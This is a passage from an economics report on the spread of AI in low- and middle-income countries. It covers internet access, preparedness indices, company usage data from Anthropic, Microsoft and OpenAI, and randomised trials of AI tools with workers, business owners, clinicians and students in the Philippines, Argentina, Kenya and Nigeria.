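| All exposed workers in Mali | about 10% |
| Finance and business services workers in low-income countries | just over two-thirds |
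| Graduates in automatable jobs in low-income countries | 72% |

In low-income countries, 13.2 per cent of graduates have jobs that AI could automate, and 72 per cent of this group are online. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that the digital divide will do little to protect them. A bank in Bamako that already keeps its accounts on computers could start using AI for bookkeeping fairly soon, while the shopkeepers and drivers whom AI might help would first need an internet connection. If AI affects both groups as the researchers expect, the country would lose some of its better jobs before most of its workers see any benefit.

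The number of jobs at immediate risk is small. Multiplying the two percentages gives 9.5 per cent of graduates, in countries where few people have degrees. Fewer than 3 per cent of all workers in low-income countries have automatable jobs. But these jobs are often well paid and in formal services, and governments in these countries have little money to support people who lose them.

The comparison of internet access across jobs doesn't separate the effect of the job from that of education. Graduates in poor countries are more likely to be online whatever their job. A secondary school head or an office manager may be as well connected as an accountant and could benefit from AI immediately. The asymmetry in access is convincing for the workforce as a whole, because shopkeepers, drivers and similar workers hold most of the augmentable jobs in poor countries, but it may be much weaker among graduates.

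Internet access also matters differently for workers who could use AI and workers whose jobs it could automate. A shopkeeper needs a connection to use AI, but an employer can automate a clerk's job even if the clerk has no internet at home. For automatable jobs, the worker's connection matters mainly as a sign that the office is likely to have computers. It does not show that automation would save money where wages are low.

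### Home internet and AI at work

Household internet access is a weak proxy for the ability to use AI at work. A nurse may have a shared phone at home but only paper records at the clinic, while a call-centre agent may have no connection at home but work online all day. Using AI in a job may also require a computer, a paid subscription, digital records and the employer's permission, none of which the surveys measured.

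The share of augmentable jobs without adequate digital access seems to depend greatly on how access is measured. Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta considered digital technology at work in Latin America and found that nearly half of augmentable jobs lacked it. In the 49 countries, only 15 per cent of augmentable jobs were held by workers without internet access at home or for personal use. The countries and exposure scores also differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, Latin America is better connected than much of Africa and South Asia, which suggests that the figure of 66.9 million considerably understates the number of workers who lack what they need to use AI in their jobs.

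The age of the data biases the estimate in the other direction, because the West African surveys date from 2021 and some of the workers they recorded as offline will have gone online since.

Lack of internet access limits AI use. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), which uses Microsoft data on 147 economies, finds that AI use rises strongly with GDP, but that people in lower-income countries who are already online use AI enough to suggest substantial unmet demand.

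### What the IMF and the World Bank recommend

Cazzaniga and colleagues divide preparedness into two stages. They call digital infrastructure and human capital "foundational" because people cannot use AI without them. They call innovation and regulation "second-generation" because these help a country get more out of AI once people can use it. Low-income countries and less prepared emerging economies should therefore start with digital infrastructure and skills, concentrating scarce public money on projects with high returns. Advanced economies and better-prepared emerging ones should focus on innovation and on adapting their laws. Every country should have safety nets and retraining for workers at risk.

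The World Bank's World Development Report for 2026, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, recommends that developing countries "adopt and adapt, then advance". Adopting means using existing AI tools, adapting means fitting them to local languages, data and needs, and advancing means developing the technology itself further. Most developing countries can benefit substantially without advancing the technology, and adapting a model costs far less than building one. To adopt AI, a country needs what the Bank calls analog foundations, such as electricity, connectivity and basic knowledge of the technology. To adapt it, the country also needs digital foundations.

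The evidence on internet access supports this order for the poorest countries. In Mali, a better AI law or a research grant would do little for the nine in ten exposed workers who are offline. But internet connections alone would not be enough. The World Bank finds that firms give lack of knowledge and high costs as their main reasons for not adopting AI.

The case for building infrastructure first is weaker in middle-income countries. People who already have internet access hold about 85 per cent of the augmentable jobs in the 49 countries. Many of these workers probably need training, suitable software or an employer with money to invest more than they need better internet infrastructure. Language may also be a barrier. Fan and Nguyen found that AI use was more likely to spread beyond the best-paid occupations in countries where English is an official language, but the AIPI has no indicator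 for language.

Fan and Nguyen found that the regulation score predicts gains from AI, and Mandon found that it lifts overperformers even among poor countries. These results do not necessarily contradict the IMF's order of priorities, because neither study compared improving institutions first with building networks first. Fan and Nguyen also could not include the AIPI's infrastructure and skills scores. The two priorities may not compete much, because a government that controls corruption is also more likely to get its broadband built.

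The case for changing the timing of social protection is stronger. Both institutions recommend social protection, but the World Bank reports that social insurance coverage is generally low in developing countries, and expanding it takes years. If office workers in poor countries lose their jobs before shopkeepers and drivers get online, those workers will need retraining and income support while the internet networks are still being built.

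## Where AI is being used

AI companies' records show who actually uses AI, whereas preparedness scores and internet surveys indicate only who could. Three companies publish figures by country: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), and Microsoft, which uses data from its own software to estimate the use of many companies' products. All three find much more use in rich countries than in poor ones, but they measure different things, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the measure.

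### What each company counts

| Source | Measure | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Economic Index | Claude conversations relative to working-age population | Other companies' products, countries where Claude is unavailable |
| OpenAI Signals | Countries' ranks by consumer ChatGPT messages per person | Business accounts, the distance between ranks |
| Microsoft AI diffusion | Share of people aged 15 to 64 who used an AI product | How much each person used it, products not on Microsoft's list |

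Anthropic divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A country with 10 per cent of that population and 5 per cent of the use scores 0.5. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or Russia, and people there who reach it through a VPN, which hides their location, count towards another country's figures. This may slightly inflate the scores of places with many VPN servers, such as Singapore.

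Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates AI use from anonymised records of activity on the company's own platforms, then adjusts for internet access, population and the market shares of different devices and operating systems. Few phones run Microsoft software, so the estimates probably involve more guesswork in countries where most people go online by phone.

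Microsoft gives a regional average to countries with too little data for their own estimate, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Nigeria, Niger, Ghana, Mali and eight other West African countries all have a figure of 10.1 per cent for early 2026. In total, 29 African economies have the same figures as at least three others. The average is probably too high for Mali, because only about a tenth of its workers in exposed jobs have internet access.

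Microsoft's data are also weak for Russia, Iran and parts of China. Murugan and colleagues list the 19 AI products Microsoft counts, which include the Chinese chatbots DeepSeek and ERNIE Bot but not ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China.

### Use in rich and poor countries

| Economy | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 70.1% |
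| Singapore | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 37.1% |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% |
| Vietnam | 21.2% | 26.5% |
| Brazil | 15.6% | 19.1% |
| India | 14.2% | 17.6% |
| Kenya | 7.8% | 8.7% |
| Bangladesh | 6.5% | 7.8% |

These are Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people using AI. Its figures for the second quarter of 2026 are slightly higher, at 73.3 per cent for the United Arab Emirates, 64.3 per cent for Singapore and 33 per cent for the United States, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (*الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %*, 2026).

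Claude use is much more unequal across countries. In September 2025, Anthropic reported scores of 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. The table below shows Singapore's figure divided by each other country's, using Microsoft's estimates for the second half of 2025.

| Singapore's use compared with | Claude | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
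| Indonesia | 13 times | 4.8 times |
| India | 17 times | 3.9 times |
| Nigeria | 23 times | 6.5 times |

The two sources agree about Canada but differ widely on the poorer countries. One reason is that Microsoft counts each user once, however much they use AI, while Anthropic's measure gives heavy users more weight. Claude may also appeal to a narrower group, since computing and mathematical tasks make up about a third of its conversations. Microsoft's figures better show how many people have tried AI, while Anthropic's may be closer to how much work people do with it, though only for Claude.

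Both gaps are larger than the gap in exposure. Singapore's exposure score is only 1.7 times India's, so something besides the mix of jobs must be lowering use in India or raising it in Singapore.

A large country can also use a lot of AI in total while most of its people use none. India accounts for 5.8 per cent of all Claude use, second only to the United States, but adoption there is concentrated, according to Anthropic's brief on the country.

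### Whether the gap has grown

Microsoft divides the world into a richer Global North and a poorer Global South.

| Period | North | South | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

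The gap in AI adoption between the North and the South has grown in every period when measured in percentage points. Adoption rose by 1.8 points in the North and 1.0 in the South, which Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* describes as growing nearly twice as fast in the North. Relative to their starting levels, the two grew almost equally, by 7.9 and 7.6 per cent, and in the second quarter of 2026 the South grew slightly faster in relative terms.

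If the gains from AI rise with the number of users, the relevant comparison is how many users each region added per 100 people. Over the whole period, the North added 5.9 and the South 3.1, so the North pulled further ahead. But the gap could also widen if the South were following the same path a few years later, because new technologies usually spread slowly at first and then speed up. The figures so far are consistent with that pattern but do not establish it.

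China makes the trend harder to interpret. Microsoft estimates that AI use there barely rose, from 16.3 per cent in late 2025 to 16.4 per cent in early 2026, while nearly every other country rose by considerably more. Because China has roughly a quarter of the South's working-age people, excluding it would raise the South's gain over that period from 1.3 to about 1.7 percentage points, still well below the North's 2.8. China's near-standstill may not be real, given the poor coverage and the missing chatbot.

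Anthropic's data also show a widening gap between countries. To adjust for population, the company adds up each country's use per person. The top 20 countries accounted for 48 per cent of that sum in February 2026, up from 45 per cent earlier (Anthropic 2026). The data cover more than 100 countries, so the share would be below 20 per cent if use per person were equal. Within the United States, the gap narrowed. The five states with the highest use per person had 30 per cent of the total in August 2025 and 24 per cent six months later.

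OpenAI's ranks don't measure how much AI use differs between countries. If every country in the top half doubled its use and no other country changed, the ranking would stay the same.

Internet access explains a good part of the gap. About 90 per cent of people in the North are online, compared with 66 per cent in the South. If the South had the North's internet access, and the same share of its online population used AI as now, its AI use in early 2026 would have been 21.1 per cent instead of 15.4, closing nearly half the gap. This is probably an overestimate, since people still offline tend to have less schooling and might take up AI more slowly. Microsoft also uses internet access to estimate AI use, so some of the relationship between the two comes from the method.

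### Countries that use more AI than their income suggests

A country with 1 per cent higher GDP per person has about 0.7 per cent higher Claude use per person, according to Anthropic's summary of its data. Ten times the GDP per person therefore corresponds to about five times the use per person.

Some emerging economies have AI adoption rates as high as or higher than those of some advanced economies. In Microsoft's figures for early 2026, Vietnam's rate of 26.5 per cent is level with Portugal's and above Japan's. Jordan's rate of 29.7 per cent is above Finland's and close to that of the United States. Colombia and South Africa also have higher rates than Japan. The mix of jobs doesn't explain this pattern. Based on the relationship Murugan and colleagues found between exposure and adoption, Vietnam's rate should be about 20 percentage points below the American rate, but it is less than 5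 points below.

High preparedness does not guarantee high use. Denmark and the United States have two of the best scores on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, but in early 2026 both had slightly lower rates of AI use than Hungary. Rwanda's preparedness is unusually high for its income level, but its rate was 7.2 per cent, below the average that Microsoft assigns to most of Rwanda's neighbours.

Language may explain some of the differences. South Korea's rate rose by 43 per cent between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, more than any other country's. Microsoft links part of this to GPT-5, an OpenAI model that was much better in Korean than earlier ones. Japan's rate rose by 34 per cent as models improved in Japanese. The evidence is mostly that use rose around the time the models improved, and both countries also have excellent internet access and many office workers, which could help explain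 the increases. If language does matter, better models in languages such as Swahili or Bengali could raise use in poorer countries even if their mix of jobs stayed the same. Thailand, Laos, Vietnam and Cambodia were also among the 15 fastest-growing countries, although a small increase from a low base can produce a high growth rate. Laos's rate grew by 31 per cent, from 6.0 to 7.8 per cent.

### Does exposure predict use?

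If exposure matters in practice, countries with more exposed jobs should use more AI. Murugan and colleagues tested this with data from all three companies: Claude use in one week of February 2026 in 114 countries, ChatGPT ranks for 2025 in 88 countries, and Microsoft's adoption rates for early 2026 in 106 countries. They found a strong relationship in each dataset. A 0.10 increase in exposure, roughly the difference between India and the United States, is associated with 12 times as much Claude use per person and an adoption rate 20 percentage points higher in Microsoft's data.

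They then checked whether exposure explains any variation between countries beyond what is explained by two simpler measures, national income per person and the share of workers in white-collar jobs. The table gives the percentage of the variation that each combination of measures explains.

| Predictors | Claude use | ChatGPT rank | Microsoft rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 77 | 81 | 61 |
| Income | 84 | 87 | 60 |
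| White-collar share | 79 | 83 | 65 |
| Income and exposure | 85 | 89 | 64 |
| Income and white-collar share | 86 | 91 | 67 |
| All three | 86 | 91 | 67 |

Exposure adds almost nothing to a model of AI use that already includes income and white-collar share. The test can't show whether exposure itself affects use, because a country's exposure score depends so heavily on its white-collar share that the two are nearly the same measurement.

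Income and white-collar share together explain about 93 per cent of the variation in exposure, so the model's estimate of the separate effect of exposure is very imprecise. With income and white-collar share held constant, the effect of an extra 0.10 of exposure on Microsoft's measure of AI adoption could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 11 percentage points to a rise of 9.

The fourth row of the table shows that adding exposure to a prediction based on income alone improves it by 2 to 4 percentage points for all three companies. Adding white-collar share instead improves it by 3 to 7 points. The kind of work people do therefore seems to matter somewhat beyond how rich the country is, as one would expect if office workers find more uses for a chatbot than farmers do. But countries with many office workers also tend to have more graduates, computers and English speakers, any of which might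 be the real cause.

Detailed task scores are not measurably better than a count of office workers at predicting which countries use AI. Scores based on what workers in each country actually do might perform better, but Murugan and colleagues did not test any.

### Firms and workers in developing economies

Company records include use at home as well as at work, so surveys of firms come closer to measuring economic use. The World Bank's World Development Report 2026 finds that adoption among firms in developing countries has surged and now matches the rate in the United States. It also finds that developing countries still lag in adoption, and that their lower exposure explains only part of the lag.

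Dividing adoption by type makes the two findings easier to reconcile. The gaps are wider for more complex uses of AI, and between small and large firms. Businesses report using AI to summarise information, write, translate, analyse data, deal with customers and develop software. A trader who translates an email to a supplier and a bank that builds AI into its lending may both count as adopters, though the effects on output are very different. Surveys of firms also tend to leave out informal businesses, which employ many workers in poor countries.

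In developing countries, the firms that adopt AI are mostly those that were already doing well. The World Bank finds that productivity, firm capabilities, earlier innovation and access to markets predict both adoption and more sophisticated use. Firms that already used other digital technologies found it easier to add AI. Weak management and poor data hold others back, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*. Early gains may therefore go to a small group of strong firms, which national averages would hide.

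A Microsoft survey suggests that some workers in emerging economies use AI in advanced ways. Rediff's *India's AI Professionals Redefine Workflows, Outpacing Global Peers* (2026) reports that 32 per cent of AI users in India use AI agents for multi-step work, twice the global average and the highest share of any country. The survey covers people who already use AI, and only 17.6 per cent of India's working-age population does. Even if the 32 per cent figure held for all of them, agent users would make up less than 6 per cent of the working-age population.

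### What people use AI for

More than half of Claude conversations in February 2026 were unrelated to paid work, with 42 per cent personal and 12 per cent for coursework. The coursework share had been 19 per cent in November. Anthropic attributes some of the fall to school holidays, so a comparison of countries in any one week could partly reflect their term dates.

In countries where few people use Claude, coding makes up a larger share of use. It accounted for more than half of use in India in Anthropic's September 2025 data, compared with about a third worldwide. Countries with high use had a wider range of tasks in education, science and business. The World Bank similarly finds that AI-related activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, is only slightly lower in middle-income countries than in high-income ones. Software seems to be one high-skill service in which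 some poorer countries have kept close to rich ones.

These differences probably reflect who has started using AI more than what each country needs from it. Anthropic finds that early adopters, who often have technical and valuable uses for Claude, still dominate in poorer countries. This can make the average conversation there look more complex than one in a rich country, where people also ask about sports results and the weather. The mix of uses should broaden as more people adopt AI. IMF economists, who examined five waves of Claude data from January 2025 to February 2026, find that use is already spreading from software into education, sales and office work.

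People in low-use countries are also more likely to hand Claude a complete task, while those in high-use countries more often revise a draft with it or ask it to explain something. Anthropic found this difference even after controlling for the mix of tasks. It classes the first pattern as automation and the second as augmentation, but these terms describe conversations, not jobs. For example, a freelance programmer in Bangalore who delegates all the routine coding may take on more clients.

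Experience might account for some of the difference. In the February 2026 data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier delegated much less than newer users. Their conversations were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, or 4 points after allowing for the task, the model, the country and other factors. If people get better at using AI with practice, countries that started early could keep an advantage even after others catch up in adoption. However, Anthropic relied on Claude to assess whether each conversation succeeded. It also has no data on people who tried Claude and gave up, so the experienced users may be people who did better from the start.

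## Trials of AI with workers and firms in emerging economies

Usage records cannot show how AI would affect people who have not yet adopted it, because the people and firms that adopt it first tend to be richer, better educated and better run. Researchers avoid this problem in trials by giving an AI tool to some people and withholding it from others, ideally by lottery, so that the two groups start out about equal and a later difference in results probably comes from the tool. Few trials have been run in emerging economies so far, and their results differ. The weakest performers gained most in some trials but lost money in one.

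### Learning from the best workers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), one of the best-known studies of AI at work, followed 5,172 agents at a large American software company who answered technical questions from small American businesses by online chat. About 80 per cent of the agents worked in the Philippines and 11 per cent in the United States.

The tool ran on GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT. Its maker trained it further on the company's support chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. It suggested replies and technical documents, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

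Most agents who received the tool got it in late 2020 or early 2021. Managers chose who went to the training sessions and when, so this was a staggered rollout rather than a lottery. The researchers therefore compared each agent's results before and after getting the tool with those of agents who did not yet have it:

$$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta\, AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

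Here *y<sub>it</sub>* is the number of problems that agent *i* resolved per hour in month *t*, and *AI<sub>it</sub>* is 1 once the agent has the tool and 0 before. *δ<sub>t</sub>* controls for changes that affect all agents, such as the tax season, *α<sub>i</sub>* for lasting differences between agents, and *X<sub>it</sub>* for time in the job. *β* is the effect of the tool.

After adjustment for individual agents and their time in the job, the gain in output was 15 per cent, from about 2.0 to 2.3 problems resolved an hour. Without those adjustments, the tool seemed to raise output by 24 per cent, partly because the agents who got it were already resolving more problems than the others. A small pilot with random assignment gave similar results, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no record of its control group, so they had to compare the pilot's users with all other agents.

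The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36 per cent more problems an hour, while the most skilled resolved no more than before and the quality of their chats fell slightly. New agents with the tool reached 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. Some of the improvement came from learning, since agents who had used the tool for a few months still finished chats faster when it crashed than they had before they got it, although crashes were rare and the estimates are imprecise. The agents' written English also improved, more so in the Philippines than in the United States.

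*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, suggests that weaker customer-service agents might benefit more from AI because they have less expertise of their own and so follow its suggestions more often. The weakest fifth of agents followed them 39 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the strongest fifth.

These findings are the main reason to hope that AI will help poorer countries catch up. Much of what good workers know is hard to write down as rules, so others usually learn it slowly from colleagues or managers. A model can learn some of it from examples and make it available to beginners when they need it. Experienced managers, specialists and doctors are scarcer in poorer countries, so a tool that supplies expertise should be worth more there. The World Bank makes this argument in its 2026 report, but adds that the gains are neither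 equal nor guaranteed.

The customer-support study supports only part of the argument. It compares agents within one company and does not report separate productivity gains for Filipino and American agents, so it cannot show that the poorer country gained more. The agents also had computers, training and an employer who paid for the software, whatever their country's preparedness score. They needed expertise in a single product, and the tool's makers could find that expertise in the company's records.

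### Closing an education gap in Argentina

Agents in one company have passed the same hiring process, so they differ less from one another than workers across a whole country do. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of people in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, recruiting 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 for an online experiment in late 2025. The less educated group had finished secondary school but completed less than half of any further course.

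Participants read an email from a fictional boss about a problem in a business such as a cafeteria. They had to study a short report, find the cause of the problem and reply with a proposed solution. The researchers randomly chose who could use an assistant running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI.

| Average score | Without AI access | With AI access |
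|---|---|---|
| Main task, less educated | 0 | 1.24 |
| Main task, more educated | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Follow-up without AI, less educated | 0 | 0.17 |
| Follow-up without AI, more educated | 0.30 | 0.37 |

The scores are in standard deviations from the average of the less educated group without AI. Access to the assistant cut the education gap in the main task by three-quarters, from 0.55 to 0.14. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it.

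In the follow-up, the less educated group kept a small part of its gain, and the reduction in the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Cruces and colleagues found that 64 per cent of those who used the assistant pasted its text whole into their answer. Among people who relied on it heavily, those who spent little time on the main task did as well on it as those who spent longer, but did much worse in the follow-up. This may not matter to a firm that only needs a good email, but a worker who pastes in the answer gains little skill to take to another job and may be easy to replace.

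The researchers graded the replies with another language model, which might favour text written by AI, but two economics students who marked a tenth of the replies by hand gave similar scores. A bigger concern is that the researchers had already loaded the report into the assistant, and the report contained everything needed for a good answer. Workers usually have to decide for themselves what the problem is and what information matters.

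### When AI advice cost Kenyan businesses money

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The owners ran food stalls, clothes shops, poultry farms and internet cafes. The researchers gave 322 of them, chosen at random, a GPT-4 adviser that answered questions over WhatsApp. The other 318 received a business guide written for small firms in developing countries. The guide was meant to make the comparison fairer, since any help might prompt owners to think harder about their business.

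The researchers had adapted the adviser to Kenya. When asked how to raise money, for instance, it would suggest family, friends or a *chama* (an informal savings group) instead of venture capital. Each answer contained three to five practical suggestions.

The researchers combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index, using three surveys before the trial and four in the two months or so after it began. The adviser's average effect was 0.05 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners whose businesses had been performing below the median did nearly 10 per cent worse because of the AI, while those above the median may have done over 15 per cent better.

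The evidence for the loss among weaker owners is firmer than the evidence for the gain among stronger ones. After correcting for testing several results at once, Otis and colleagues report in their appendix that the probability of seeing such a large effect by chance was 2 per cent for the weaker owners and 9 per cent for the stronger ones.

Weaker and stronger business owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Weaker owners more often cut prices and spent money on advertising, while stronger owners chose ideas that suited their business. For example, one internet cafe began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash introduced a popular new detergent and sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

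The same advice can raise one firm's profits and lower another's. Suppose the adviser makes ten suggestions, five of which would each add 3 per cent to profits and five of which would each subtract 3 per cent. An owner who adopts four good suggestions and one bad one gains about 9 per cent, while an owner who adopts one good suggestion and four bad ones loses about 9 per cent, so the average effect across the two is about zero.

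The researchers worked out this explanation from the messages and survey answers after the trial, so it is less certain than the results. The surveys may also have ended too soon to judge some of the advice, because advertising and lower prices cost money immediately but may take months to bring in regular customers.

It is also unclear how many owners already used AI. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the trial's researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that 80 per cent had never used it, but the appendix records 36 per cent as using ChatGPT at least once a week, and the two figures cannot both be right. If the higher level of use is correct, many owners in the comparison group had a similar adviser of their own, which would make the effect of the researchers' adviser look smaller.

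Judgement in this trial differed from schooling. About 90 per cent of the owners had at least started college, so low performers were often educated people with struggling businesses. The pattern is also not limited to poorer countries. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which experienced developers gained from AI and beginners showed little benefit.

This result is less hopeful for poorer countries than the one from customer support. If open-ended AI advice helps only people who can already judge it, places with few experienced managers will benefit less. Much of what managers and professionals do is open-ended, and theirs are the exposed jobs that the IMF most expects AI to improve.

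### Clinics and classrooms

Shortages of expertise matter most in health care. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in OECD countries. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma often treat patients without a senior colleague to consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, tested an AI tool with 103 of these officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a private company.

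The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, read the officer's notes during the visit and raised an alert if something looked wrong. Its instructions described the Kenyan treatment guidelines. The model cost 4 US cents per patient.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits thought the officers with AI did better work. Their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times those of officers without AI, and their odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But the trial found no clear benefit to patients' health. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the group without AI.

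After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, though the plausible range runs from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The adjustment probably reverses the comparison because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across clinics. At the busiest clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. About 98 per cent of patients recovered without a treatment failure, so AI had little room to improve the result. Penda's regular audits and feedback may have reduced the potential benefit further. The tool might therefore help more in clinics with worse care, provided they have the computers to run it.

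Officers also often failed to act on good advice. In a sample of 1,000 serious alerts, experts rated 92 per cent of the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The experts thought 72 per cent of the officers' decisions on whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Some Kenyan business owners, by contrast, had acted on poor advice. In both trials, the benefit depended on people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

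Heeding the tool can change the outcome of a visit. A clinical officer in Nairobi told Michigan Public (2026) that it helped her notice an infant's heart defect, which she said she would have missed on any other day. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Cases this serious are rare, so measuring how often AI catches them would require a far larger trial, with more than 100,000 patients according to an estimate reported by Agweyu and colleagues.

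The tool may pay for itself even without a measurable effect on health. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group, a difference almost four times the cost of the model. That comparison leaves out the cost of computers, digital records and the staff to maintain them.

Evidence of this quality is unusual. The World Bank found that only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

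In education, the World Bank ran a trial in public secondary schools in Nigeria's Edo State. Vota (2025) reports in *Generative AI Now Proven to Advance Learning Outcomes in Nigeria* that 800 students took part. Researchers randomly selected students for a six-week after-school programme, where they learned English with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, and compared them with students outside the programme.

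Students in the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a final test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, according to the World Bank. In English alone, the programme's main aim, the gain was 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* describes the overall gain as nearly two years of typical learning in six weeks, larger than the gains from 80 per cent of the education programmes it was compared with. The two-year figure reflects how little students in such schools normally learn in a year as much as it reflects the effect of AI. The trial measured the whole programme, including the extra hours of study, so it cannot show how much the students would have gained from the same hours with a teacher or a textbook. Better English could help some of them get office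 or call-centre work, but six weeks is far too short to test this.

### What decides who gains

The kind of task explains much of the difference between these results. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues sort tasks by how much knowledge they require, how clear the goal is, how much their parts depend on one another and how much the worker must know about the setting. They call a task complex if it is demanding in at least three of these ways. Beginners tend to gain the most from AI on simple tasks, but they don't consistently gain the most on complex ones.

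| Work | Goal | What the AI could not know | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support chats, mostly in the Philippines | Clear | Little | Weakest agents gained most |
| Business case in Argentina | Clear | Almost nothing | Less educated adults gained most |
| Patient visits in Kenya | Clear | Anything the officer did not write down | Better records, no clear change in health |
| Running a business in Kenya | Open | Local customers, rivals and costs | Stronger owners may have gained, weaker ones lost |

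Four studies are too few to prove a general rule, and they also differ in country, year and AI model, but the pattern makes sense. People can benefit from following the AI's suggestions when nearly all of them are good, and those who know the least have the most to gain, but people need some skill to choose between suggestions when good and bad ones are mixed.

The effects of AI also depend on how a firm divides work between AI and people. *The impact of GenAI on jobs and work organization*, a research brief, describes a telemarketing firm where AI found likely customers and people did the persuading. This helped the more skilled agents but could put the less skilled at a disadvantage, because more of the cases left to them were difficult.

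The Filipino agents, the Argentine adults and the Nigerian students worked in English or Spanish, for which AI companies have plenty of training text, so these trials were an easy test of how well AI handles language. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, describes a harder setting, in which staff switch between languages and rely on local knowledge. They have to check whether the AI's text is correct and suits the situation, which can use up much of the time saved on writing, and they may have to justify the text afterwards.

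Supervision might protect the people most at risk from bad advice. The researchers who ran the Kenyan business trial suggest giving the AI an owner's accounts, adding warnings about moves that destroy profit margins, and passing important decisions to a human adviser. They did not test these measures, so their value is unknown. Penda's experience shows that even good advice needs this kind of support. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of the same clinics, found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Before that study, Penda had tried an earlier version and concluded that it needed to fit the alerts into the visit without overwhelming staff, and to work closely with clinicians to get them to use the tool.

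### Access, prices and wages outside the trials

Every trial relied on technology that many workers in poorer countries lack. The Kenyan owners already had WhatsApp, the Argentine participants needed a personal computer, and Penda had spent years building digital records. The results therefore show what AI can do for people who have access to it. If a tool raises its users' output by 15 per cent but only one worker in ten can use it, the whole group's output rises by 1.5 per cent.

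Gains at a few firms also do not necessarily mean gains for the whole economy. A car wash that sells more with AI's help may be taking customers from a nearby competitor. If every car wash got the same advice, competition might erase the extra profits, and customers would benefit instead through lower prices or better service. The trial could not measure these effects because its 640 owners were scattered across Kenya.

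The customer-support study had no data on wages or hiring, so it is unclear who kept the gains. Managers thought some agents earned larger bonuses, which made up an estimated 20 to 40 per cent of pay, but companies often raise their targets when too many people meet them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could handle the same number of problems in 12 per cent fewer working hours. Unless customers asked for more help, the tool could therefore reduce the number of Filipino agents employed.

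## Hiring, outsourced services and remittances so far

The customer-support study could not show whether the company later hired fewer agents. Job advertisements show such decisions early, because a firm can stop recruiting long before it dismisses anyone. Poorer countries can also lose income through decisions made abroad, for example when an American company uses AI instead of an outsourcing firm or a Russian employer needs fewer migrant workers.

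### Job advertisements in Asia

The broadest evidence comes from a chapter on labour markets in the IMF's October 2026 outlook for Asia and the Pacific. It uses about 40 million online job advertisements from 19 economies, from low-income to advanced, with monthly data up to April 2026. *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서* (Lee, 2026), a Korean account of the chapter, reports that advertisements for occupations highly exposed to AI fell by almost 10 per cent relative to those for less exposed ones.

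The IMF economists compared occupations within the same country, industry and month, using the exposure scores of Pizzinelli and colleagues, so the result would not change just because Indian banks cut all their hiring in one month. They also allowed for whether people can do the job from home. Advertisements for the two groups of occupations moved almost together before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the gap opened in 2024 and 2025.

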